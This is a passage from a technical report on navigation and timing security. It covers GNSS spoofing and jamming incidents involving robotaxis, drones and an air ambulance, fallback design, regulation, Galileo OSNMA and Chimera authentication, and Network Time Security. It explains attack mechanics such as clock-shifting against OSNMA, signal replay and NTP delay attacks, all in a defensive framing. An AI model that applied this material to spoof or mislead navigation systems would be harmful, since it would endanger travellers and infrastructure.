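The authorities described the cause only as a "system malfunction". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese news site, says that 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy that stopped them in place. If this unofficial account is right, the cars responded as their designers intended, and that response created the danger.

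The explanation would also mean that the cars stopped for the wrong reason. A car's cameras and LiDAR still work without a data link, so most of the cars could presumably have driven to the side of the road. According to the same commentary, a draft of China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving, completed on 16 June 2026, requires the system to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance with what it has on board.

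A car that has lost its position is worse off than one that has lost its data link, because it may be unable to determine which side of the road has a shoulder. A car can prepare for this by continually storing a short escape route, defined relative to its surroundings instead of in map coordinates. An instruction such as "Follow the right-hand lane marking for 100 metres, then stop beyond it" remains usable for a few seconds after GNSS fails.

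### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions. This incident had no known connection with spoofing either, but it shows what happens when many vehicles send requests for help at once.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power outage but sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm the safest choice. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts also suspected a loss of mobile phone service. Waymo did not explain to Axios why the cars had stopped for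 so long.

Handing over to a person works for isolated faults, but a fault shared by many cars can produce more requests than people can answer. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. A normal load of 15 a minute causes little delay. If a blackout raises the load to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 40 cars a minute. After five minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait ten minutes.

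The stopped cars endangered people outside them. San Francisco's mayor told reporters that the city had received reports of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles. Gioino reports that at a hearing in March 2026, the head of the city's emergency department complained that its responders had to move the cars themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Stanford CIS noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Treating each car as an independent vehicle makes that difficult.

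Safety figures for individual cars can hide this problem. Suppose each of 1,000 cars makes one unplanned stop in every 10,000 hours. If the stops are independent, the city has about one every ten hours. If a single cause stops all the cars together, the city has none for about 14 months of continuous operation and then 1,000 at once, even though the rate per car is the same.

GNSS interference can also disrupt many cars at once, since one transmitter can affect every receiver for kilometres around. A fleet operator therefore needs a plan for losing GNSS across a whole district. During a power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves. It has since begun giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights are out. An operator could do the same for interference by telling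 cars, before they enter an affected area, to rely on their other sensors. The warning would have to come over a link that the interference had not disrupted.

### Drones that cannot trust the way home

Many drones respond to trouble by flying back to their takeoff point. This return-to-home function works when the radio link fails, but it relies on the drone's position data, which is in doubt during spoofing.

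The drone flies until its estimated position equals the stored home position h. If the estimate is wrong by an offset d, the drone ends up at h − d. A spoofer that shifts the estimate 300 metres east therefore brings the drone down 300 metres west of home. If the offset keeps growing, the drone never settles.

Hovering also carries risk. Most drones use GNSS to hold their position, and without it a drone in a five-metre-per-second wind could drift 300 metres in a minute. The drone could instead fly home using its compass and clock. From two kilometres away at 10 metres per second, a heading error of five degrees would put it about 175 metres off course, and an uncorrected crosswind of three metres per second would add up to 600 metres.

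Landing on the spot is ArduPilot's default response when the position estimate fails, and it needs only a height sensor and a clear patch of ground. It is probably the best option over a field but may be the worst over a crowd or a motorway, so a drone with a downward camera should check what is below it first. It is better to choose the fallback for each part of the route before take-off, while the position is still reliable.

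### Abu Dhabi's robotaxis during the Iran war

Some operators say their vehicles can keep driving when satellite navigation is disrupted. In March 2026, interference from the Iran war disrupted satellite navigation across the Gulf. Autogo, part of the Abu Dhabi technology company K2, began commercial robotaxi service on the city's Yas Island on 13 March, during the disruption.

A K2 director told The National, an Emirati newspaper, that the cars compare GPS with their cameras and LiDAR in real time. If the system finds an anomaly, he said, it "automatically discards the false signal" and uses the other sensors to keep an accurate position. He added that safety "hasn't been a question at all". These are the company's own statements, and the article gives no measurements of position error, count of rejected signals or record of how often the staff intervened.

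During the newspaper reporter's ride, the safety officer on board never touched the steering wheel. The report does not establish whether the car was receiving false signals at the time. Autogo could also fall back on the officer and on a control centre that could override the car's decisions, and a fully unattended service would have neither.

The company's account is still plausible. A small, well-mapped island suits LiDAR map matching, and the false positions that spill over from a conflict are often easy to reject. Success in Abu Dhabi would therefore be weak evidence that the system could withstand a slow, targeted attack such as FusionRipper.

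### An air ambulance in New Mexico

An aircraft cannot stop in the air. Its equivalent of a minimal risk condition is to be on the ground, and landing requires more accurate position data than any other part of the flight. Crews therefore rely on a series of alternatives to GPS, each with its own requirements.

On 14 May 2026, a Beech C90 air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Both pilots and both flight nurses died. The aircraft had left Roswell at about 23:52 the previous evening to collect a patient in Ruidoso. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events but no cause.

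| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:58 | Recorded position broadcasts, until then two or three seconds apart, become about a minute apart |
| 00:00 | The controller tells the crew they are 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot reports the loss of GPS and asks for a heading |
| About 00:05 | An air traffic supervisor contacts the military to stop the jamming |
| 00:07 | The recorded broadcasts return to their normal interval |
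| 00:08 | The crew report seeing Ruidoso, and the controller clears them to approach by sight |
| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military that it can resume, and the broadcasts become sparse again |
| 00:15 | The aircraft hits the Capitan Mountains at about 9,950 feet |

The crew's flight briefing included a notice that GPS might be unavailable within 240 nautical miles at 10,000 feet until 00:29 that night. But just after reporting the loss of GPS, the pilot asked for an approach that relies on it, and only later requested the airport's instrument landing system, which uses ground transmitters.

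That alternative may not have been available either. The charts prohibit both approaches if the crew has not received the local altimeter setting, and another notice listed the airport's automated weather broadcast as out of service. The preliminary report does not establish whether the crew could have obtained the setting another way. Approaching by sight required neither GPS nor the altimeter setting, but it made the crew responsible for avoiding the terrain. The sky was clear, but there was no moonlight, and the mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport.

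In ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026), retired airline pilot John Cox said that losing GPS "should not result in the loss of an airplane" and asked why a crew that could see the runway would fly into a mountain. Terrain warning systems usually get their position from GPS, so jamming could also have removed that protection, but the preliminary report does not mention such a system. The final report, due in 2027, should state a cause.

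Other accounts have gone further than the investigators. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary report as the agency's first to find that jamming was a factor. The preliminary report records the jamming and the pilot's loss of GPS but lists neither as a cause. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin for the department's aviation operations, makes the weaker claim that jamming may have contributed to the loss of navigation.

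According to the laboratory's page, some of the jamming in that region is meant to protect civilian aircraft from spoofed signals used in some tests at the nearby White Sands Missile Range. The Army placed powerful jammers around the range because it judged that pilots are safer with no position than with a false one. That is reasonable if pilots notice the loss and have another way to navigate. One of the three other aircraft that lost GPS that night had difficulty identifying a ground-based navigation aid and needed extra help from the controller.

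### Rules for sources that disagree

Before a system can choose a fallback, it needs a rule for which sources to keep using. A majority vote is unreliable if the sources that form the majority can all fail together. Suppose a data centre has four time sources. Three are servers with GPS receivers on the same roof, and the fourth gets its time by optical fibre from a national laboratory. If a spoofer shifts GPS time by a millisecond, the false time wins the vote three to one.

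Designers can avoid this by listing what each source depends on and giving one vote to each group of sources that a single event could falsify. The data centre then has two conflicting votes, one for GPS and one for the laboratory. This removes the apparent majority without losing any real information. The software can't determine which vote is wrong, so it should hold over on its local clock and alert someone.

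Some position sources depend on GNSS in ways that are easy to miss. A phone's Wi-Fi position comes from a database of network locations built from other phones' GNSS positions. A car's LiDAR positioning may start its search from a filter estimate that false GPS fixes have already shifted.

Software should correct a clock gradually, by running it slightly fast or slow until the error is gone, which engineers call slewing. Slewing never makes time run backwards, and it avoids sudden jumps, which can stop sensors from publishing data, as happened in the DejaVu experiments. At a common limit of 500 parts per million, correcting 0.2 seconds takes 400 seconds. With that limit, an attacker who controls the time source can shift the clock by only 43 seconds a day.

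The clock remains wrong during a gradual correction, so each timestamp should carry an estimate of its error. Correcting the clock in one large step is acceptable at start-up, before other programs depend on the time. Programs that measure durations should use a separate counter that only moves forward and that no outside source can set.

After rejecting a source, the system should quarantine it before using it again, continuing to check its values without acting on them. A strong signal alone is poor evidence of recovery, because the receiver may still hold false orbit data. In New Mexico, the aircraft's position broadcasts returned to normal for less than three minutes before becoming sparse again. An automated system that switched back immediately would have had to change position sources twice in that time.

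The length of the quarantine is a compromise, because the coasting estimate gets worse as the software waits. After 60 seconds, the inertial position in the earlier example may be 18 metres out, so it cannot reveal a returning GPS position that is ten metres wrong. The software can still use motion sensors to check whether GPS reports the right movement over the last few seconds, but a false position with a constant offset would pass that check. Before readmitting GPS, the car needs to compare it with something fixed, such as a landmark on its map. ArduPilot's seven-second reset avoids a long wait but may readmit a false signal.

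A software agent can often postpone an action more easily than a vehicle can. When two dates conflict, it can also act on whichever date is safer for each decision. In the earlier example of the slow clock, if one source gives 3 February and another gives 3 March, the agent should treat the supplier's certificate as expired and the form as urgent. If it must not publish a document before 15 February, it should wait. The agent can make all of these decisions without working out which date is right, but it should refer a payment that depends on the exact date to a person.

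Finally, the system should log the reason for every rejection, fallback and return to service. EU rules already require an automated vehicle that begins a minimal risk manoeuvre to record the reason, the date, the GPS coordinates and a timestamp accurate to within one second. During a spoofing attack, however, the coordinates and timestamp could be wrong. A more useful log would also contain the value from each source, the size of the disagreement, the rule the software applied and the reading of the forward-only counter.

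### What the rules require

The EU regulation has been in force since September 2022, and the Commission has since amended it. In its original form, it requires a fully automated vehicle to diagnose its own faults and to stop if a failure prevents it from driving. The vehicle must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless the failure is severe, and must stop in the safest place that the traffic and road allow. It may leave this stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, only after its own checks or an operator confirms that the cause is gone. The performance requirements do not set a separate test for false positions.

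UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first worldwide regulations for fully autonomous driving. The vote on 24 June 2026 covered two parallel texts, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle security company. Countries have to write the first, a Global Technical Regulation, into their own law. The second, UN Regulation 185, lets countries recognise one another's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

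Under these rules, a system that relies on a person to take over must check that the person is ready before handing over, and must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody responds. The rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how or where, according to a guidance proposal summarised in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The vehicle could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next exit or in a parking space.

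The Wuhan stop would therefore be hard to judge under the UN text. The draft rules also restrict unreasonable disruption of traffic, which might cover the stop. But SAE points out, in a comment on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reaches the required condition in an unsafe place. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the topics listed for later versions include remote assistance and connectivity, which contributed to the trouble in San Francisco and reportedly in Wuhan. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029.

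Aviation regulators mostly rely on advice to crews. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised its bulletin on GNSS interference in July 2024, and the FAA issued a safety alert to operators in January 2024. Both documents are non-binding and recommend that crews look for notices of expected interference, watch for signs of it in flight, compare their position with ground-based navigation aids, and report any interference.

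Article 15 of the EU AI Act more broadly requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. They must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. A false time or position could fall under either duty, but the article does not limit coasting or specify when a system should stop.

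Article 15 also does not apply directly to most of the vehicles discussed here. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and ships' equipment to their own safety laws, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The article applies directly to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, both of which depend on accurate time. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists the amending law among recent news as having entered into force.

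## Satellite signals that can be authenticated

A spoofer can falsify a satellite's navigation message, the range that a receiver measures from the signal, or both. A cryptographic check on the message does not authenticate the range. Galileo has offered civil users such a check since 24 July 2025. Checks on civil ranging signals were still being tested in late 2026.

### Tags first, keys later

Galileo's authentication service is Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which anyone can use for free. The signal has too little room for the simplest design, which would be to sign every message with a private key that only the operator holds. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), the message runs at 125 bits per second and has 600 bits in every 30 seconds for OSNMA. The shorter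 of OSNMA's two signature types takes 512 bits, so a single signature would fill most of that space.

A tag is much shorter. It is a code computed from the data and a secret key, and OSNMA requires only 40 bits of it. A random guess would be right about once in a trillion attempts (2⁴⁰). However, anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, because both tasks need the same key. OSNMA solves this problem with an existing broadcast protocol called TESLA. The satellites transmit the tag first and publish its key later, when the key no longer helps a forger.

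Receivers also need proof that a published key came from Galileo. The operator therefore makes the keys as a one-way chain. It picks the last key at random and applies a function F repeatedly to get the earlier ones:

Kᵢ = F(Kᵢ₊₁)

F is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The operator publishes the keys in the opposite order, starting with the root key K₀. Anyone can then use a new key to compute the old ones, but not the next one. The operator has to sign only the root key.

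The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) describe the receiver's part in detail. In outline, the receiver has to:

1. check the signature on the root key with Galileo's public key
2. store the orbit and clock data from one 30-second block
3. store the tag from the next block
4. take the key from the block after that, and apply F until the result matches a key it has already verified
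5. compute the tag from the stored data and the new key, and compare it with the stored tag.

Only some of the satellites transmit OSNMA data at any moment, but their tags also cover the other satellites' messages.

The receiver can get the public key in step 1 from a download or from the satellites. To check a broadcast key, it needs the root of a Merkle tree, a number that it stored earlier. The tree condenses 16 possible messages, each of which can contain a public key, into this number. The satellite sends a new key with four intermediate values, and the receiver uses them to recalculate the root and compare it with the stored one. The operator expects to use the same tree for more than ten years.

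### A chain of three keys

A small example shows how the steps fit together. Let F(x) be the remainder when x² is divided by 3,233, and suppose the operator picks 2001 as the last key, K₂. Then:

K₁ = F(2001) = 1547

K₀ = F(1547) = 789

The operator signs 789 and publishes it. A satellite then transmits its orbit data, represented here by the number 46. The tag is the last two digits of the product of the data and the key K₁, which is 1547. Since 46 × 1547 = 71,162, the satellite transmits the tag 62 in the next block and publishes the key in the block after that.

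The receiver computes F(1547), gets 789 and concludes that the key belongs to the signed chain. It then multiplies 46 by 1547 and finds that the tag is right. To change the data to 47, a forger would have needed the tag 09, but could not have calculated it before 1547 became public. The satellite uses the key 2001 for the next tag. If the receiver was in a tunnel when the satellite published 1547, it can calculate 1547 from 2001 once 2001 arrives.

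With numbers this small, anyone could reverse F by trial and error. OSNMA uses standard hash functions such as SHA-256, and there is no publicly known practical way to reverse them.

### The time a receiver must already know

Once 1547 is public, anyone can calculate that the false data 47 need the tag 09. If a receiver's clock is several minutes slow, an attacker can send the receiver 47, 09 and 1547 in that order, and every check will succeed, because by that clock the tag arrived before the key was public. The receiver therefore needs the time before it can rely on the signal that normally provides it.

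The receiver needs to know the time only roughly. The European Union's guidelines require its clock to be right to within 15 seconds, and the time in the signal to differ from that clock by less than 15 seconds. A forged signal that passes can therefore be at most 30 seconds behind the true time, which is too short a delay for the attacker to have learned the key. Receivers with worse clocks can use "slow" tags, whose keys the satellites publish 300 seconds later than usual. These tolerate a clock error of up to 165 seconds. Beyond that, the receiver must not use OSNMA.

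Receivers usually get this time from a small battery-powered clock that keeps running while they are off. A clock that drifts by 15 parts per million stays within 15 seconds of the correct time for about 11 days and within 165 seconds for about four months. A receiver that has been in storage for longer needs another source, such as a secure network connection. Under the usual NTP settings, a delay attack can cause an error of at most half a second, which is harmless here.

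Setting this clock from the satellites weakens the protection. According to the guidelines, the time a receiver computes from authenticated data is not itself authenticated. A spoofer who can shift that time slightly might move the clock in small steps until an old key looks new. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication*, found that attackers could falsify a receiver's reference time while still meeting OSNMA's synchronisation requirement. One safeguard is to keep a separate clock for OSNMA that satellite signals cannot set.

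### How quickly OSNMA works

The two official documents give these figures:

| | Ordinary tags | Slow tags |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between tag and key | about 30 s | about 330 s |
| Largest permitted clock error | 15 s | 165 s |
| Satellites broadcast tags for at least four satellites in view | every 30 s, at least 95% of the time | every 240 s, at least 95% of the time |
| First authenticated data and position, receiver has the public key and a verified chain key | 130 s | 460 s |
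| The same, receiver has only the public key | 300 s | 520 s |
| The same, receiver has neither | up to 6 hours | up to 6 hours |

The start-up times are 95th percentiles. The last one is so long because the satellites broadcast the public key only every six hours. A receiver with an internet connection can download the key instead. After start-up, the delay matters less because the receiver can keep using the last orbit data it verified, which stay valid for much longer than 30 seconds.

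The 95% availability figures are minimum levels that the operator plans to meet over a year, and actual performance may be better. They exclude anything outside the operator's control, including interference, so they do not indicate how well OSNMA works during an attack.

### What a valid tag leaves unproven

The hope that authenticated signals will end spoofing can be written as an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

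1. Data pass the check only if Galileo sent them.
2. If Galileo sent the data, the ranges measured from the same signal are genuine too.
3. An attacker cannot stop the check from working.
4. Every receiver makes the check and ignores satellites that have not passed it.
5. Therefore, the receiver's position is genuine.

Premise 1 is sound as long as the receiver's clock is roughly right and the operator's keys remain secret. However, it concerns only the origin of the data, not its quality. OSNMA also authenticates messages from satellites that the operator has marked as unhealthy, so the receiver has to check for that warning separately.

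Premise 2 fails when a signal is replayed, because a rebroadcast signal still contains valid tags and keys. OSNMA's time check tolerates 15 seconds, which is 1.5 million times the ten-microsecond delay in the earlier example. Synchronised receivers can reject a recording played back minutes later but not a live rebroadcast, so the European Commission's *Observer* (2025) is only partly right that they can reject replayed signals. The receiver guidelines state that a position computed with OSNMA "cannot be considered authenticated", because nothing has verified the ranges.

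OSNMA makes some of these attacks harder. A spoofer that generates its own signals can copy the orbit data in advance, because they rarely change, but it cannot predict the tags, so it has to read each tag bit from the real satellite or guess it. The guidelines suggest that receivers use these unpredictable bits to resist replay, alongside checks on signal power, direction, motion sensors and the internal clock.

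Premise 3 failed in a field test without any spoofing. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) describes how the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute used a stationary receiver to record real jamming in eastern Estonia. The receiver never completely lost the satellites, but authentication failed for some of them and became less available overall. A receiver can measure a range even in heavy noise by matching a long stretch of known code, but to authenticate the data it must receive every bit of a tag and its key correctly. If one bit in 1,000 is wrong, a 480-bit block of tags and keys arrives intact only about 62% of the time. A receiver can recover some of the loss by combining data from several satellites.

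A failed or missing authentication is therefore weak evidence of spoofing where jamming is common. Wang and colleagues also found that a single broken message can temporarily interrupt authentication.

These interruptions matter most when premise 4 is false. Most receivers combine Galileo with GPS, whose civil signals have no tags. If a receiver relies on GPS alone when it loses OSNMA, an attacker can bypass the cryptography without breaking it. A receiver that uses only authenticated satellites avoids this, but it has fewer satellites in normal conditions and may have no position during jamming. A compromise is to keep using GPS but mark the position as unauthenticated, so the vehicle's software can apply tighter limits or rely more on other sensors.

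Many receivers do not perform the OSNMA check. OSNMA uses bits that earlier versions of the message left spare, so older receivers work as before but do not benefit from it. Under the guidelines, manufacturers of new receivers decide how to use the result, and the EU has no plans to certify receivers for OSNMA. A navigation program that gets only coordinates from its receiver cannot determine whether the check passed.

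The European Union's service definition also sets a legal limit on OSNMA, which "can only be used for non-safety critical purposes" unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it. The document defines non-safety critical purposes as those for which a failure could not cause injury or death. A carmaker therefore cannot use OSNMA alone to justify steering by satellite position.

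### The first year of use

The largest group of users so far has OSNMA because it is mandatory. Since December 2025, every newly registered lorry and bus in the EU has needed a smart tachograph that supports it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Tachographs are hard to protect because the driver may have a motive to falsify the position and sits close to the receiver. A demonstration project for these devices combined OSNMA with other anti-spoofing techniques.

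The centre also reports that the Japanese company Furuno has presented an OSNMA timing receiver for critical infrastructure. Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positioning on its new patrol vessels, and the chipmaker Qualinx has built OSNMA into a chip for wearables and asset trackers. The centre lists self-driving vehicles and drones only as emerging possibilities.

The report gives no count of devices, or of attacks that OSNMA has exposed. It is good evidence that manufacturers can build the check into ordinary products, but it gives little evidence of how much spoofing the check prevents. The service lets a receiver identify data that fail the check, but the centre writes that it "does not prevent spoofing" and offers no protection against jamming.

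### Hiding a secret in the ranging code

To authenticate a range, the operator has to make part of the ranging code unpredictable, because a spoofer can produce a fully public code in advance.

The American design, Chimera, changes small pieces of the public code. *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) describes how it works. The satellite uses a secret key to choose positions in the code and inserts markers there. The receiver records the signal and waits for the operator to publish the key. It then calculates where the markers should be and looks for them in the recording. The receiver must have recorded the signal before the key became public, so, as with OSNMA, it needs to know the approximate time.

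A spoofer that sends only the public code will match each random marker about half the time. The chance of matching 20 of them is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. In practice, the signal is weaker than the background noise, so the receiver cannot read a single marker reliably and must combine many.

Chimera has two channels for publishing keys. The slow channel uses the navigation message and takes minutes. The fast channel sends keys over the internet, and in current tests each key covers 1.5 or 6 seconds. The difference is important for a moving vehicle because, unlike orbit data, ranges change constantly. A car at 25 metres per second has travelled 150 metres in the six seconds before it can confirm a position. It can bridge that gap by dead reckoning. With the accelerometer bias of 0.0098 m/s² from the earlier example, the error after six seconds is

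½ × 0.0098 × 6² ≈ 0.18 m

After three minutes on the slow channel, it would be about 160 metres.

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service (SAS) encrypts a whole component of the signal, called E6-C, instead of inserting markers. On 16 September 2026, five operational satellites transmitted the encrypted signal over Europe for two hours. Receivers in the Netherlands and at Jammertest in Norway used it to compute their positions, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026), from the EU space agency EUSPA, calls this the first civil position for which both the data and the measured distances to the satellites were authenticated. Five satellites are one more than the minimum for a position fix, so the test shows that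 the method works but not how reliable a full service would be. Validation and accreditation are due in 2027, before the service can start.

| Service | Authenticates ranges | Speed of the check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo OSNMA | No | Key about 30 s after the tag | Operational |
| Galileo SAS | Yes | Not in real time | Tested with five satellites |
| Galileo OS-A, for the open signals of second-generation satellites | Yes | Not in real time | Planned |
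| Galileo Public Regulated Service | Yes | Real time | Available to authorised government users |
| Chimera | Yes | Seconds by internet, minutes by satellite | Experiment on one satellite |

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) launched Chimera's test satellite, NTS-3, on 12 August 2025, after delays. AFRL's *Navigation Technology Satellite* gives its planned operating life as one year. A single satellite can show that receivers find the markers, but it cannot supply the four ranges needed to calculate a position. The fast channel's data format is still an early draft, and Cole and Shah describe an adapted Chimera only as a proposal for a future civil GPS service. Before the launch, the US Space Force was still considering how to bring NTS-3's technology into new GPS satellites (Albon, 2025, *Launch delays hamper near-term impact of GPS experimentation program*).

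Neither design fully prevents replay attacks. An attacker who rebroadcasts the whole signal also rebroadcasts the markers or the encrypted code, without having to understand them. The attacker cannot make the signal arrive early, so every range measured from the rebroadcast is too long. A receiver with a very accurate independent clock could notice the delay, but one with an ordinary quartz clock could not do so for long, because the clock can drift by ten microseconds in less than a second. ESA claims only that SAS and OSNMA together will let receivers reject "a wide range" of spoofing attacks.

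### Other constellations, low orbits and ground transmitters

In September 2025, the European Commission wrote that no GNSS provider other than Galileo's offered open authentication to civil users. GPS still lacked it in April 2026, when the U.S. Space Force (2026) listed the basic civil signal, which has no authentication, as the fully operational one. Galileo may partly make up for this, since its satellites will in future also transmit authentication information for GPS navigation data, according to EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. A receiver could then check the messages of both systems, though not the GPS ranges.

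Signals from satellites in low orbit can help when GNSS is jammed, because these satellites are much closer to the user. GPS satellites orbit at 20,200 kilometres, so a satellite 1,000 kilometres overhead that transmitted with the same power and a similar antenna would produce a signal about 400 times as strong. A jammer at the same distance would need about 400 times the power to block it. But each low-orbit satellite covers a smaller area, so a global service needs many more of them.

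Changing the frequency also helps against jamming. TrustPoint, an American company developing a low-orbit navigation service, transmits in the C band, well away from the GNSS frequencies. In August 2026 it announced that a commercial receiver had tracked its signals while GNSS was jammed, according to Inside GNSS's *TrustPoint and NovAtel Demonstrate C-Band Navigation Through GNSS Interference* (2026). The service was not yet on sale. The test concerned jamming, and a signal that survives jamming still needs authentication to resist forgery.

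The main ground-based alternative is eLoran, which sends timed low-frequency radio pulses from tall towers. Its signals are far stronger than those from satellites and travel hundreds of kilometres. RNTF reported in November 2026 that Indonesia was working on such a system with the GAUSS Research Foundation. eLoran is accurate to tens of metres at best, so it could not keep a car in its lane or reveal the kind of half-metre shift that FusionRipper uses. It could expose a false position that places a ship 80 kilometres inland, and it could give an OSNMA receiver the rough time it needs from a source that a GNSS spoofer does not control.

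## Protecting time and location data on networks and inside machines

Other machines can still get a false time from a time server that has an authenticated satellite receiver. The time passes through networks, switches and programs before an application uses it, and each step needs its own protection.

| Step | Main protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite to time server | Authenticated signals, such as OSNMA | Replay |
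| Time server to client, over the internet | Network Time Security | Delay, or a dishonest server |
| Master clock to other computers on a local network | PTP authentication or MACsec | Delay, or a compromised device that has the key |
| Network port to operating system | Hardware timestamps and access permissions | Malicious software with administrator rights |
| One program or control unit to another | Authenticated messages with a freshness value | A compromised sender |
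| Operating system to application | Access permissions, and a check against the original source | A program that copies the time into plain text |

### Network Time Security

Network Time Security (NTS) lets a client check that an NTP reply came from the right server and that nobody changed it on the way. Under the IETF standard, the exchange has six steps:

1. The client opens a connection to a key server using TLS, the protocol that protects web pages, and checks the server's certificate.
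2. Both sides derive two secret keys from this connection, one for the client's requests and one for the replies.
3. The key server sends the client a supply of cookies and, if needed, the address of a separate time server. In the suggested design, each cookie contains the two keys, encrypted with a master key that only the servers have.
4. The client sends the time server an NTP request with a random identifier, one cookie and an authentication tag computed with the request key.
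5. The time server decrypts the cookie, recovers the keys and checks the tag. It replies with its timestamps, the same identifier, a new cookie and a tag computed with the reply key.
6. The client discards the reply unless the tag is correct and the identifier matches a request that is still open.

The client stores the cookies, so the time server doesn't need to keep any data about its clients and can serve very large numbers of them. The slow public-key calculations happen only when the client sets up its keys, so they don't disturb the time measurements. The client normally uses each cookie only once, so an observer can't use them to recognise a laptop as it moves between networks. The timestamps are sent unencrypted because the time is not secret.

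NTS has a start-up problem similar to OSNMA's. A computer that does not know the time cannot tell whether the key server's certificate has expired. An attacker can exploit this only with the private key of an expired certificate, but such keys do leak. The IETF suggests that clients save the time regularly and reject any certificate that expired before the last saved time. A computer that saved the time on 1 March would then reject a certificate that expired on 20 February, even if its clock had reset to 1970.

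An attacker who controls the connection can also block the NTS key exchange, and a carelessly written client will then fall back to unprotected NTP. The standard advises against this fallback unless the user explicitly agrees.

NTS has seen "very little adoption", Nijveld wrote in *Securing time with NTS*, partly because there is no large public group of NTS servers that software can use by default. An experimental pool had about 20 servers in July 2026, according to IETF (2026) meeting minutes. Use may grow because Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, plans to make the NTS-capable program ntpd-rs its default for setting the time, according to Trifecta Tech Foundation's *Blog posts for ntpd-rs*.

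### Why cryptography cannot remove a delay attack

Suppose a client's clock is correct and messages normally take 20 milliseconds in each direction. An attacker holds each request for 10 milliseconds and lets the replies pass. If the server takes one millisecond to answer, the four NTP timestamps are 0, 30, 31 and 51 milliseconds, and the client computes

offset = ½[(30 − 0) + (31 − 51)] = 5 ms

Every tag verifies, and the client sets its correct clock 5 milliseconds fast.

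The same timestamps could also come from a network without an attacker:

| | With the attack | Without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Client's clock before the exchange | Correct | 5 ms slow |
| Request takes | 30 ms | 25 ms |
| Reply takes | 20 ms | 25 ms |
| Timestamps | 0, 30, 31, 51 | 0, 30, 31, 51 |
| Correction the clock needs | None | 5 ms forward |

The client has the same data in both cases but needs a different correction in each, so no calculation on that data can be right both times. Even the strongest cryptography cannot change this, and the client can only limit the error.

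The error cannot exceed half the round trip, and a client that knows the shortest possible travel time can lower that limit. Let D be the measured round trip, excluding the server's processing time, and let m be the shortest time in which a message could travel one way. The error, half the difference between the two travel times, is largest when one message takes m and the other takes the rest, D − m:

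largest error = ½[(D − m) − m] = D/2 − m

In the example, D is 50 milliseconds. A client with no information about the route must set m to zero, so its clock could be wrong by up to 25 milliseconds. If the client has a value of 20 milliseconds for m, the limit falls to 5 milliseconds, which is the error the attacker caused. The client needs to get m from something the attacker can't influence, such as the length of the cable. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so m is at least 5 milliseconds for a server at the end of 1,000 kilometres of fibre.

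A client can therefore limit its error by setting a maximum round trip. To keep the error below 10 milliseconds without knowing m, it must reject any round trip longer than 20 milliseconds, which requires a nearby server. But an attacker can stop the client from synchronizing by delaying every exchange past this limit, and the client must then rely on holdover.

Using several servers or network paths helps if the attacker controls only some of them, because the client can compare the answers. If every path leaves the building through the same router, an attacker who controls that router can delay the traffic on all of them. NTP clients also favour the fastest of their last eight exchanges with each server, which defeats an attacker who delays only some packets but not one who delays all of them equally.

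### Security options for PTP

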